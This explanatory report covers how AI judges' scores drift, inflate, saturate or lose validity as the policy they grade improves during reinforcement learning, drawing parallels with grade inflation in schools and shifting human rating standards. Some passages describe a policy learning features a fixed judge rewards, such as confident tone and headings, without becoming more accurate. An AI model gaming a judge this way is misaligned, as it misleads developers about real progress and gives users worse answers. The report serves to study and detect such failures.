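# How AI judges' standards shift as the models they grade improve

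## What does it mean for a judge's standards to shift?

Developers of large language models often train one model, called the policy, with grades from another, called the judge. These grades are known as AI feedback. The method suits tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a travel guide or giving advice, where no program can check the result and human graders are slow and expensive. The policy's average score normally rises during training, and developers treat the rise as progress. But a score of 7 near the end of training may not mean what it meant at the start. The judge may have become more lenient, or the scale may have too little room at the top to distinguish better answers. The judge may also be unchanged but unable to detect the errors that remain.

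### The training loop

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the standard training loop in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, where it is the baseline for their own method. They took 7,500 real user requests and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each one, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 256 requests, and the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 against the rubric. An algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy answered the next batch, and the loop repeated until it had gone through all the requests three times.

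The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's score with the average of the eight answers to the same request. If all eight get the same score, whether 7 or 9, the policy learns nothing from that request. The judge may write a page of comments before giving a score, but the loop discards them and keeps only the score, which on a ten-point scale carries at most 3.3 bits of information.

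When a rubric has several criteria, the score usually combines them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the judge's marks on each criterion. A judge's standard therefore includes the criteria, their weights, and how good an answer must be to earn a given mark.

The scores discussed so far are absolute, but a judge can also compare answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise judge as a function that takes a request and one answer and returns a number, and a pairwise judge as one that takes a request and two answers and returns the better answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that using pairwise judges in training is complicated because a preference between two answers does not give either one a reward.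 The method in *RRC* (2026) solves this by comparing the answers to a request with one another and ranking them by their number of wins.

A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, so it gives no absolute score that could rise over time. If the judge compares a policy's answers only with each other, half of them win at every stage of training, however good they are, so the win rate shows neither inflation nor progress. If it compares them with a fixed opponent's answers, the win rate can rise, but only until the policy wins nearly every time. A pairwise judge's preferences can still change, and an average would not reveal that shift in standards.

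### Fixed, co-trained and replaced judges

Whether the judge itself can change depends on how developers run it. "The judge" has to mean the model's weights, the prompt, the rubric and the random sampling settings together, because a change to any of these can change the scores.

In the simplest arrangement, the judge stays fixed. Ye and colleagues used either GPT-4o or a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The training experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used an outside model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the judge calls cost about $12 for 50 training steps. A fixed judge provides what *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) calls a stationary objective, a target that does not change as the policy moves towards it. The same work uses "critic" in the usual reinforcement learning sense, for a separate component that estimates how much reward the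 current policy can expect and has to keep learning as the policy changes. Other authors call the judge itself a critic, evaluator, grader or verifier.

Some developers train the judge along with the policy, so the standard the policy is trained to meet changes as the policy does. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model wrote answers, graded them, trained on the resulting preferences and then graded again in its updated form. Its developers reported that the model's judging improved along with its answering and called this "a kind of virtuous circle", though they expected the gains to level off. Large production models have since adopted the arrangement. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a single network that uses the same weights to answer and to judge, and reinforcement learning trains both abilities together.

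The judge itself can also change. Many teams use a judge hosted by another company, and Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the provider can change the model, or someone can edit the scoring prompt, without announcement. Li writes about teams monitoring a finished product, where a falling score may mean a worse product or only a different judge. The same ambiguity arises when the judge changes during a training run, though there the score is usually rising, which may mean a better model or only a different judge.

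In some mixed cases, the judge model may keep its weights while its standard changes by design. For example, Shan and Shao describe systems that keep rewriting their rubrics as the policy improves. They see the appeal, since criteria written for weak answers may not suit strong ones, but warn that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops and "criterion drift".

### What a rising average can hide

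If the average score rises from 6 to 8, the answers may have improved. But several other things could produce the same rise, alone or alongside a real improvement.

Score inflation means that the judge gives the same answer a higher score than it did before. If an answer stored on the first day scored 6 then and scores 6.5 now, that is evidence of inflation, provided repeated scoring has ruled out chance. It is not evidence of inflation when the new policy's answers score higher than the old policy's, because the answers are different.

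Judge drift is the wider term for any change over time in how a judge scores fixed answers, whether it becomes harsher or more lenient. The average score can rise even as the judge becomes harsher, if the policy's improvement raises scores by more than the harsher judging lowers them. To detect drift, Li keeps an anchor set of answers with human labels and has the current judge rescore the answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and labels stay fixed, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the labels.

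A judge's scores are saturated when nearly all answers receive the same score, so the score no longer separates them. Ye and colleagues describe the usual case, in which many satisfactory answers reach the top of the scale and differences among them, even ones the judge mentions in its comments, have no effect on training. The average score then looks excellent. Scores can also bunch elsewhere on the scale. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, defines saturation of a benchmark as a reduced range of discrimination, "often but not always near a scale ceiling". *RRC* reports a related problem in experiments with a pointwise judge whose reward was the probability it assigned to a positive verdict. Those probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, which left little room to distinguish two answers of similar quality.

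Loss of validity is the hardest of these to notice because it can happen without any change in the judge. The judge scores fixed answers as before, but its scores track true quality less well on the policy's new answers. A judge with fixed weights, prompt and settings, and no memory between calls, gives the same text the same score apart from sampling noise, which arises because language models choose their words partly at random. This noise is not negligible. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had six judge models score a pool of research proposals twice under identical conditions. Agreement between each model's two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.82, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the noise does not push scores consistently up or down, so on average such a judge cannot become more lenient towards a given text.

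A fixed judge's standard can still fail. Suppose a judge treats a confident tone and tidy headings as signs of accuracy. This does little harm on early answers, because the answers with those features also tend to be the careful ones. Training then rewards tone and headings wherever they occur, so the policy learns to produce them whether or not the answer is accurate, and they stop being useful signs of accuracy. The judge would still give every stored answer its old score. Researchers who train judges alongside the policy call feedback that no longer fits the policy "stale", as in the title of *No More Stale Feedback* (2026). How often and how badly fixed judges fail in this way is an empirical question.

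The terminology is not settled. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with human graders because the material it grades has changed, which this report calls loss of validity. The distinction matters because rescoring an anchor set reveals a change in the judge, but shows no change if the judge is the same and only the answers are new.

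### Splitting a gain between the policy and the judge

S(p, j) is the average score that judge j gives to policy p's answers. When both the policy and the judge have changed, a team can compute four of these averages if it has stored the old and new policies' answers to the same requests and still has access to both versions of the judge. The numbers are invented.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
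| Old policy's answers | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| New policy's answers | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The training log contains only two of these, 6.0 at the start and 8.0 at the end, for a reported gain of 2.0. The other two cells make it possible to split the gain, but in two ways:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, old) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(new, old)] = 1.2 + 0.8

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] = 1.5 + 0.5

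Each line lists the policy's share first and the judge's share second. With the old judge held fixed, the policy accounts for 1.2 points and the change of judge for 0.8. With the new judge held fixed, the policy accounts for 1.5 and the change of judge for 0.5, which is how much higher the new judge scores the same old answers. Neither split is the correct one. Economists face the same problem with price indices, where measured inflation depends on whether they use last year's basket of goods or this year's. A team can average the two policy figures and report 1.35, but that is also a convention.

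The two splits differ by 0.3 because the new judge's scores exceed the old judge's by more on the new answers than on the old ones. Perhaps the new judge rewards real strengths that the old one missed. Or it may favour habits that the policy happened to acquire, which seems a particular danger when the same network is both judge and policy. The four averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

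Neither the old judge's gain of 1.2 nor the new judge's 1.5 shows how much the answers really improved. If human experts graded both sets of stored answers on the same scale and found a gain of 0.4, both judges would have overstated the improvement, the old one by 0.8 even though its standards had not changed. Using the same judge for both sets removes the effect of changes in the judge but not the judge's errors, which may be larger on the new answers. To check for those errors, a team needs evidence from outside the table, either human labels or a reference judge, meaning a stronger or independent judge that takes no part in training. *VeriFine* (2026), for example, uses a separate judge built on human annotations. If the training judge's rewards keep rising but performance under the separate judge does not, *VeriFine* treats the gap as a sign that the rewards have stopped reflecting real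 gains.

The table also works only if both judges score the same stored answers. *Autorubric* tested whether the gains depended on the judge used in training by having another model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade the starting policy and the policy after 25 steps. But the test used newly generated answers, so both the answers and the judge differed from the original measurement. The paper describes the result as pointing in the expected direction but inconclusive.

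### Origin, order and resolution

Averages leave out a good deal. A judge can start to prefer quite different answers while its average stays exactly where it was. Zhang and Yang's model of a judge makes room for this. They developed it for the replacement of one judge version by another, and it gives the score of answer x under judge version v as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) lists assessments of the answer on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and the dot means multiplying each assessment by its weight and adding the results. The offset b_v is a constant that raises or lowers every answer's total by the same amount. The increasing function g_v converts the total into a score on the judge's scale, so a higher total never yields a lower score. A new version of the judge may differ in the offset,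 the weights or the function, and the consequences depend heavily on which one changes.

In an invented example, answer A gets 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and answer B gets 5 for accuracy and 8 for clarity. The old judge weights accuracy at 0.7 and clarity at 0.3, adds no offset and reports the weighted total unchanged. It gives A 7.1 and B 5.9, for an average of 6.5.

If only the offset changes, say to 0.5, the scores become 7.6 and 6.4. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. The answers stay in the same order, and anyone who knows the size of the shift can convert old scores into new ones. But with a pass mark of 6, B would now pass even though the answer hasn't changed.

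If the weights trade places, so that clarity counts 0.7 and accuracy 0.3, A falls to 5.9 and B rises to 7.1, while the average stays at 6.5. This is a change of order, and no conversion table can undo it. For example, the old judge gave 6.5 both to an answer with 6.5 on each criterion and to an answer with 8 for accuracy and 3 for clarity. The new judge gives the first 6.5 and the second 4.5, so no rule based only on the old score can produce both new scores. Zhang and Yang prove the general result that a single increasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by some positive number, and that otherwise some pairs will swap places in any sufficiently varied set of answers.

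A judge loses resolution when the function g_v becomes nearly flat over the range where the answers fall. Totals of 7.1 and 5.9 might then come out as 7.04 and 6.98, which both round to 7 on a whole-number scale. The judge may still comment accurately and specifically on each answer, because the fault lies in converting its assessment into a number. Recalibration can't restore the difference between the answers, because the scores no longer contain it. The three version upgrades that Zhang and Yang studied most closely gave them one example of each kind of shift.

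The model is an idealisation, as they acknowledge. Nobody observes z(x) directly, so the scores can show which kind of change occurred but not which criterion gained weight. The model also assumes that both versions assess the criteria identically and differ only in how they combine them, but the written justifications in their own data suggest that this is not quite true.

In a training loop the answers also change, so problems can arise even when the offset, the weights and the function all stay fixed. If g_v flattens near the top of the scale, an improving policy will push its answers into the flat part and the scores will saturate. The scores can also lose validity, because z(x) is the judge's assessment of soundness or accuracy, not the soundness or accuracy itself. A policy that learns to raise this assessment without making its answers sounder or more accurate will still get higher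 scores.

These kinds of change also harm training to different degrees. GRPO uses only the difference between each answer's score and its group's average, so adding 0.5 to every score in the group cancels out. Uniform inflation therefore makes the reported curve and any fixed pass mark unreliable, but it doesn't change what the policy learns. A change in how the judge ranks answers trains the policy toward different answers, possibly without changing the average score. When the judge loses resolution, it gives the answers in a group equal scores, so the policy learns nothing from them. In the invented table above, the new judge added 0.5 to the old answers' scores and 0.8 to the new ones', so its inflation was not uniform and there is no reason to expect it to cancel out.

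## What does grade inflation in education show?

Schools and universities have been trying to interpret rising averages for much longer than AI developers have. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026), written from inside Harvard, reports that 30% of students in the university's philosophy courses got an A in 2015–16 and 66% did in 2025–26. The grades alone cannot show whether students produced better work, whether they had outside help with it, or whether teachers became more lenient.

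### Grades after ChatGPT

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied how grades changed when students gained a tool that could do some of their assignments. The data covered 507,076 enrolments at a large, selective public university in Texas, in 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days before that autumn's exams ended.

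Chirikov used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Simply comparing grades before and after ChatGPT's release would mix its effect with everything else that changed in those years.

The design needs a measure of how much of each course's work a chatbot could do. A language model read every course's syllabus from August 2022 and listed the tasks that students had to complete. The share of those tasks that involved writing or coding is the course's exposure, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.24. Since the syllabi predate ChatGPT, instructors could not have chosen the tasks in response to it. Chirikov then estimated this equation:

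Y_ct = α_c + λ_t + β(Post_t × Exposure_c) + ε_ct

Y_ct is the share of A grades in course c in year t. The course constant α_c accounts for lasting differences between courses, such as a generous department, and the year constant λ_t accounts for anything that moves grades in all courses together. Post_t is 0 up to 2022 and 1 from 2023, and ε_ct is the remaining noise. The coefficient β measures how much more the share of A grades rose in exposed courses than in unexposed ones.

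Suppose the share of A grades rises from 40% to 41% in a course with no writing or coding, and from 45% to 59% in a course made up entirely of writing and coding. Then β is 14 − 1 = 13 percentage points. The subtraction makes sense only if the share would have changed equally in both courses without ChatGPT. Chirikov tested whether exposed courses were already diverging from the others before ChatGPT's release and found no significant evidence that they were.

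The real estimate was also 13 percentage points (standard error 3), or about 30% of the 2022 average share of A grades, which was 44%. It describes the difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding and a course with none. For a course of average exposure, it implies a rise of only about 3 points. The average share of A grades across all the courses rose to 48% in 2025.

Most of the new A grades seem to have gone to students who would otherwise have finished just below an A. The shares of A-minus and B-plus grades fell by 4 and 3 points, while the share of C grades hardly moved. These estimates give little support to Chirikov's comment to Axios, in *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*, that "We have a C student who is now an A student". Grades within exposed courses also bunched more closely, an early step towards saturation.

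### Changed submissions or laxer marking?

Students might have earned these grades by learning more with AI's help, or stronger students might have moved into the exposed courses. Chirikov distinguished these explanations from AI-written homework by looking at how much homework counted towards the final grade. Students who had become better writers should have done better in supervised exams too. If students were using AI to do their homework, the rise should be concentrated in courses where homework counted for more.

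The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade. In courses where homework made up no more than the median 30% of the grade, the exposure effect was 1.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In courses above the median, it was 16.1 points larger. If instructors had generally become more lenient, grades would have risen in both groups, so the pattern suggests a change in the work students handed in. An instructor who applied the same standard in 2025 as in 2022 would still have awarded more A grades.

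The study cannot show whether the university as a whole became more lenient, because the yearly constant absorbs any loosening that affected all courses equally. It also cannot rule out leniency confined to courses with a lot of written homework. Instructors who could no longer tell which essays were students' own may have stopped marking any of them down. Chirikov checked that instructor turnover did not account for the result, but the same instructor can also change standards. The records do not show which students used AI, and they give one final grade per student instead of separate marks for homework and exams.

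Chirikov also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI could help much less, and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence because the estimate was 6 points with a standard error of 9, which is compatible with both no effect and the 13 points found for writing and coding. A 2025 study by Hausman and colleagues, which Chirikov cites, provides better support. It compared the same students' grades in take-home and in-class courses at an Israeli university and also found that grades rose where students worked at home.

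Supervision seems to matter in Britain too. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation ‘weaker’ in subjects with more in-person exams* (2026) reports that the share of top degrees rose faster in performing arts and computing than in economics and physics. The underlying analysis, by Freddie Pflanz for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), covers 2015 to 2025 (HEPI, *Ten-year analysis finds striking differences in grade inflation across subject areas*, 2026). Chatbots were available for only the last few of those years, so they probably account for only part of the difference. They also cannot explain most of the rise in A grades in Harvard's philosophy courses, where the share had already reached 58% in 2021–22.

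### Grades that rise faster than test scores

Researchers look for evidence that grading standards have loosened by comparing grades with standardised test scores. American high school grades have risen by 0.48 points on a four-point scale since the mid-1980s, but FutureEd's *New Evidence Highlights Potential Long-Term Costs of Grade Inflation* describes results on two national tests, the ACT and NAEP, as flat or falling over a similar period.

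*Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) compares the grades of students with similar test scores. Between 2004 and 2013, the average grade in Los Angeles high schools rose from 2.25 to 2.45. Grades rose by 0.23 among students who scored close to the average on a state test, and by 0.34 among those who scored more than three standard deviations above it. Students with similar scores were therefore getting higher grades years before ChatGPT. The comparison assumes that an average score represented about the same attainment in 2013 as in 2004.

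Even so, the gap between grades and scores may not mean that teachers judged the same work more leniently, because grades cover things that tests do not. DeLuca and Holden (2026), in *Is an A still an A?*, argue that rising grades in Canada partly reflect better teaching, with clearer goals and more feedback. They also describe policies under which teachers grade achievement separately from effort and behaviour. In Zhang and Yang's model, such a policy changes the weights, so an excellent essay handed in late may get a higher grade than it once did, even if teachers judge its quality the same way.

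Denning and colleagues also estimated how lenient grading affects students. They measured the leniency of each teacher in Los Angeles and Maryland by how far grades exceeded what the students' test scores and other characteristics would predict. Students whose teachers were one standard deviation more lenient scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. They were also less likely to finish high school or go to college, and they earned less in the years the data covered.

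The estimated loss in lifetime earnings, added up over all of a teacher's students, is $213,872 for each year of teaching. The loss to each student is small. FutureEd, which reported an earlier total of $160,000, put it at $42 to $133 a year.

Leniency at the pass mark had different effects from general leniency. Teachers who were more likely to turn an F into a D raised high school graduation rates by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and did not lower later test scores, although fewer of their students enrolled in bachelor's programmes. The average grade alone would not distinguish the two kinds of leniency.

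The harm probably arises because students study less when good grades come easily, but the researchers did not observe how much anyone studied. Lenient teachers also tended to be less effective at raising test scores, which makes it harder to attribute the whole loss to their grading. The study compares teachers with one another, so it does not estimate the harm done by the rise in grades over time.

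### England's unexplained firsts

The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, tried to divide a rise in grades into explained and unexplained parts in *Analysis of degree classifications over time* (2026). Across the 142 universities and colleges in the data, the share of graduates who got a first, the highest class of degree, rose from 15.8% in 2010–11 to 28.8% in 2023–24.

The Office for Students fitted a logistic regression that estimates each graduate's probability of getting a first, given their university, subject, age, entry qualifications and year of graduation. It then calculated what share of later graduates would have received firsts if universities had awarded them as they did in 2010–11. The difference between that share and the actual one is the unexplained part.

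| Year | Actual firsts (%) | Expected firsts (%) | Unexplained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 15.8 | 15.9 | −0.1 |
| 2018–19 | 29.4 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
| 2020–21 | 37.7 | 15.8 | 21.9 |
| 2021–22 | 33.3 | 15.5 | 17.7 |
| 2022–23 | 29.6 | 16.4 | 13.2 |
| 2023–24 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 11.1 |

The 11.1 points in the last row amount to nearly 40% of the firsts awarded that year. These unexplained firsts were not necessarily undeserved. The regulator accepts that better teaching could account for some of the rise, and the model doesn't capture that effect because entry qualifications reflect only what students knew before their degrees began.

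Better teaching is a less plausible explanation for the sudden rise during the pandemic. The share of firsts rose by 6.4 percentage points between 2018–19 and 2019–20, while the expected share stayed at 16.0%. Emergency changes to assessment seem a more likely cause, and the model also counts their effects as unexplained.

Degree classes can also rise without any change in how markers grade individual essays and exams. Universities use algorithms to turn module marks into a degree class, and the Office for Students' *Proportion of first class degrees falls for third consecutive year* lists changes to these algorithms among the possible causes of higher degree classes. Kernohan (2026), writing for the higher education site Wonkhe, describes two practices that concerned the regulator. Some universities calculated a student's result in several ways and awarded the best one, and some left out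 the lowest marks. Similarly, changing the weights in an AI judge's rubric can raise overall scores even if the judge grades each criterion as before.

Kernohan mainly objects that the model is too simple and treats 2010–11 as "the perfect year". Goldsmiths, a London university with many arts students, ranks near the top for unexplained good degrees, but it admits many of those students on their portfolios, which the model ignores.

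The entry qualifications also changed in meaning during the pandemic, when teachers' assessments replaced the usual school exams. The first students affected graduated in 2022–23. The expected share of firsts had stayed between 15.5% and 17.0% for more than a decade, but it rose from 15.5% to 17.7% in the two years to 2023–24. If teachers were more generous than examiners, these students' entry grades would have overstated their ability, and the model would have predicted too many firsts. About a third of the recent fall in unexplained firsts comes from the rise in the expected share, so part of the apparent return to stricter standards may be due to generous entry grades.

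### Harvard's cap on A grades

Universities can also limit top grades directly. In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences adopted a cap that will limit A grades in most undergraduate courses to 20% of students plus four, or 24 in a class of 100 and 6 in a class of 10. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect in autumn 2027, though a dean has urged instructors to follow it already.

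A cap makes A grades scarce again, so they can separate the best students in a class from the rest. But it does not hold the standard for an A constant. If every student in a course improved, or submitted a chatbot's essay, the maximum number of A grades would be the same. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial by The Harvard Crimson's editorial board, argues that Harvard has confused a common distribution of grades with a common standard. It points to highly selective courses such as Mathematics 55, where an excellent student may miss an A only because their classmates are excellent too. Win rates among a policy's own answers likewise don't show whether the answers have improved overall.

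In Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), Chirikov says that rising grades are not necessarily wrong and that flat grades do not make an assessment valid. Chirikov favours examining what each assessment measures, rather than quotas, as the main remedy. Rinard, who voted for the cap, is also doing some of this, with a three-hour final and further written exams in class.

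### How far the comparison with AI judges holds

Researchers could separate the causes of rising grades only with a measure from outside the grades, and only to the extent that this measure had stayed the same. Chirikov used the difference between supervised and unsupervised work, and Denning and colleagues used state tests. A developer who has only the training judge's scores has no such measure. Marking old work again would show directly whether the marker had changed, but none of these researchers had stored essays to re-mark.

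The reasons teachers grade leniently apply less well to AI judges. Chirikov cites research showing that instructors have an incentive to grade generously when student evaluations affect their promotion, and that schools inflate grades to compete for students and jobs. FutureEd also describes pressure from administrators who forbid zeros and allow unlimited retakes. A fixed model has no career to protect, and the policy it grades does not evaluate it. The evidence on lenient teachers therefore gives no reason to expect a fixed judge to loosen its standard, although the developers who choose the judge and write its prompt may have their own reasons to like rising scores.

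The harm from leniency may also differ between students and models. Students can respond to easy grades by working less, but uniform inflation has no effect on what a policy trained with GRPO learns.

Chirikov's result is the closer parallel, since the standard can stay the same while the submissions change. But a chatbot's essay may be better than the one the student would have written, so the grade can be right about the essay and wrong only about the student's ability. In AI training, users will eventually receive the policy's answers, so a better answer is a real gain however the policy learned to write it. The danger is that the judge overrates the answer itself, and Chirikov had no independent ratings of the students' essays to show whether instructors had made that mistake.

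## Do people grade more harshly or more leniently as the work improves?

Researchers usually check AI judges against human ratings, but human standards also shift with the work people see. Whether people become harsher or more lenient depends on the task. People who rate good work on a scale tend to become harsher once they no longer see weak work. People who search for rare faults may start to count milder problems as faults, or they may start to miss real faults, especially if they learn after each decision whether they were right.

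### Lower scores for the same speech

Speech synthesis researchers often measure quality with a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners give on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, tested how far this score depends on what else the listeners hear. They started from an existing test in which 304 people rated samples from 187 systems. The systems covered more than a decade of research and included some natural speech. They ran four new tests with 200 other listeners. Each new test kept roughly the top half of the systems from the previous test, ranked by their original scores. The last test included only the top 11, five of which were natural speech.

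| Systems in the test | Ratings per system | Largest drop from original score | Significant differences among the top 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original) | 304 | – | 2 |
| 93 | 128 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 46 | 256 | 1.11 | 17 |
| 23 | 384 | 0.89 | 25 |
| 11 | 384 | 1.28 | 25 |

Some systems' scores fell by more than a point even though the systems hadn't changed. The largest drop, 1.28 points, was for a 2011 system that was in the top 11 in the original test and came last in the narrowest one. Many listeners in the narrowest test gave a 1 to samples from the top 11, which nobody had done in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute this to range-equalizing bias, the tendency to use the whole scale whatever the quality of the samples. The best systems' scores hardly changed, and the largest rise was 0.15 points.

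Listeners did keep some absolute sense of quality. Even in the narrowest test, they gave high ratings more often than low ones, although they had never heard the poor systems.

The harsher ratings were also more informative. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 systems, the original test found significant differences in only 2, while the narrowest test found them in 25. Larger samples can't be the main reason, because the 93-system test had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found significant differences in 11 pairs. In Zhang and Yang's model, the listeners' scoring function became steeper over the range where good systems fall. This helped listeners tell good systems apart, but a given score no longer meant what it had in the original test.

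Part of the drop may have other causes. The new tests used different listeners, and Cooper and Yamagishi picked the top systems by scores that did not reliably separate systems of similar quality. They also describe an earlier experiment that is closer to what happens when a technology improves. Researchers retested three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones, and the old systems ranked in the same order but scored a full point lower.

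The same thing may have happened to Tacotron 2, a speech synthesiser. Its developers reported a score of 4.53 in 2018, but later studies reported 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that it is "not at all valid" to compare these tests directly, because the listeners, sentences, training data and steps of the rating scale differed. They offer the decline only as a possible sign of the bias.

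People who grade a policy's answers could produce a similar pattern. If each round's graders see only that round's answers and spread their scores over the whole scale, the average score could stay flat while the answers improve.

### Widening the category as clear cases become rare

Graders often have to decide whether a fault is present instead of giving a mark. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied how such decisions change when clear cases become scarce. In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 trials. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students who kept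 seeing equal numbers of dots from each half did not change their judgments.

Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. As instances of a category become rarer, people widen the category to include cases they used to exclude. This happened even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they asked students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best. When blue dots became more common, students narrowed the category.

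In another experiment, which was closer to grading, participants acted as an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, a person who checks AI answers for serious errors might start to count clumsy wording as a serious error once real ones are rare. Their error count would then fall more slowly than the actual number of serious errors.

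The strength of the effect outside the laboratory is less clear. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) asked 138 students whether each of 240 short statements described part of a mental illness. As descriptions of clear symptoms fell from 33% to 4% of the statements, the students' concept of illness widened, but only slightly (p = 0.02). The researchers calculated that the study had only a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor describe experiments in which people's judgements of women's body size shifted in this way but their judgements of men's did not, so the effect probably depends partly on the subject matter.

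One explanation that Albrecht and Spektor discuss, range–frequency theory, would also account for the speech results. It treats a judgement J as a mixture of two comparisons with recent items:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the worst and the best recent items, from 0 to 1. F is the share of recent items that it beats, and w is the weight that the rater gives to R. In an invented example, an answer has a true quality of 7 and the rater weights R and F equally, so the rater's judgment, J, is their average. If recent answers range from 2 to 9 and this one beats 70% of them, R is 5/7, or 0.71, and J is about 0.71. If recent answers range only from 6 to 9 and it beats 20% of them, R is 1/3 and J is about 0.27, so the rater now thinks the same answer is poor rather than good.

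The theory also suggests that a few plainly bad answers among the good ones might help keep a grader's standards steady. Albrecht and Spektor report that in a 2022 study by Levari, the effect shrank or vanished when the range of the rare category widened at the same time, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. It is unclear whether AI judges need the same help, because a small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on a similar sequence showed the opposite bias.

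### Missing rare faults

Radiologists and airport screeners have the opposite problem. In breast cancer screening, cancer might be present in 0.5% of images (Wolfe, 2022, *How one block of trials influences the next*). When targets are this rare, people miss a larger share of them and usually raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

They describe it with two quantities from signal detection theory:

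d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a grader can tell faulty answers from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the grader is to call an answer faulty. Suppose a grader catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Then d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. If the grader later catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%, d′ is almost unchanged at 2.58, but c has risen to 0.76. The grader can still tell the answers apart as well as before, but greater reluctance to flag them has tripled the share of faulty answers missed, from 10% to 30%.

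Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. People were far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The pooled difference in criterion was 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant.

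These results seem to contradict those of Levari and colleagues, whose participants became readier to report the rare category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference, because Levari's participants never learned whether they were right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, they gave 51 people a version of the dot task, once with feedback after every trial and once without, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't.

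Their explanation depends on what a person can monitor. Someone who gets no feedback knows only their own answers, so they may notice that they are saying "not blue" nearly every time, suspect that they have become too strict, and relax. With feedback, the same person learns that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and becomes more cautious.

Caruso and colleagues expected feedback to enlarge the low-prevalence effect in visual search too, and the shift in criterion was indeed 0.97 standard deviations larger with feedback after every trial than with none (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). But other results did not support a strong role for feedback. Summaries given at the end of a block made no reliable difference, though all six of those estimates came from a single publication. Feedback also did not change how the shift varied with the rarity of the targets. And since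 0.97 is about half the average shift, people searching without feedback probably became more reluctant to report a target as well. Feedback seems to strengthen the effect in visual search, but it reversed the effect in the dot task.

The pooled shift of 1.80 may be too large. Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

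Expertise only partly prevents people's standards from shifting. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells when these became rare, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group shifted much. Novices who did the feedback task first stayed reluctant in the next task, even though it gave no feedback and half the cells were blasts.

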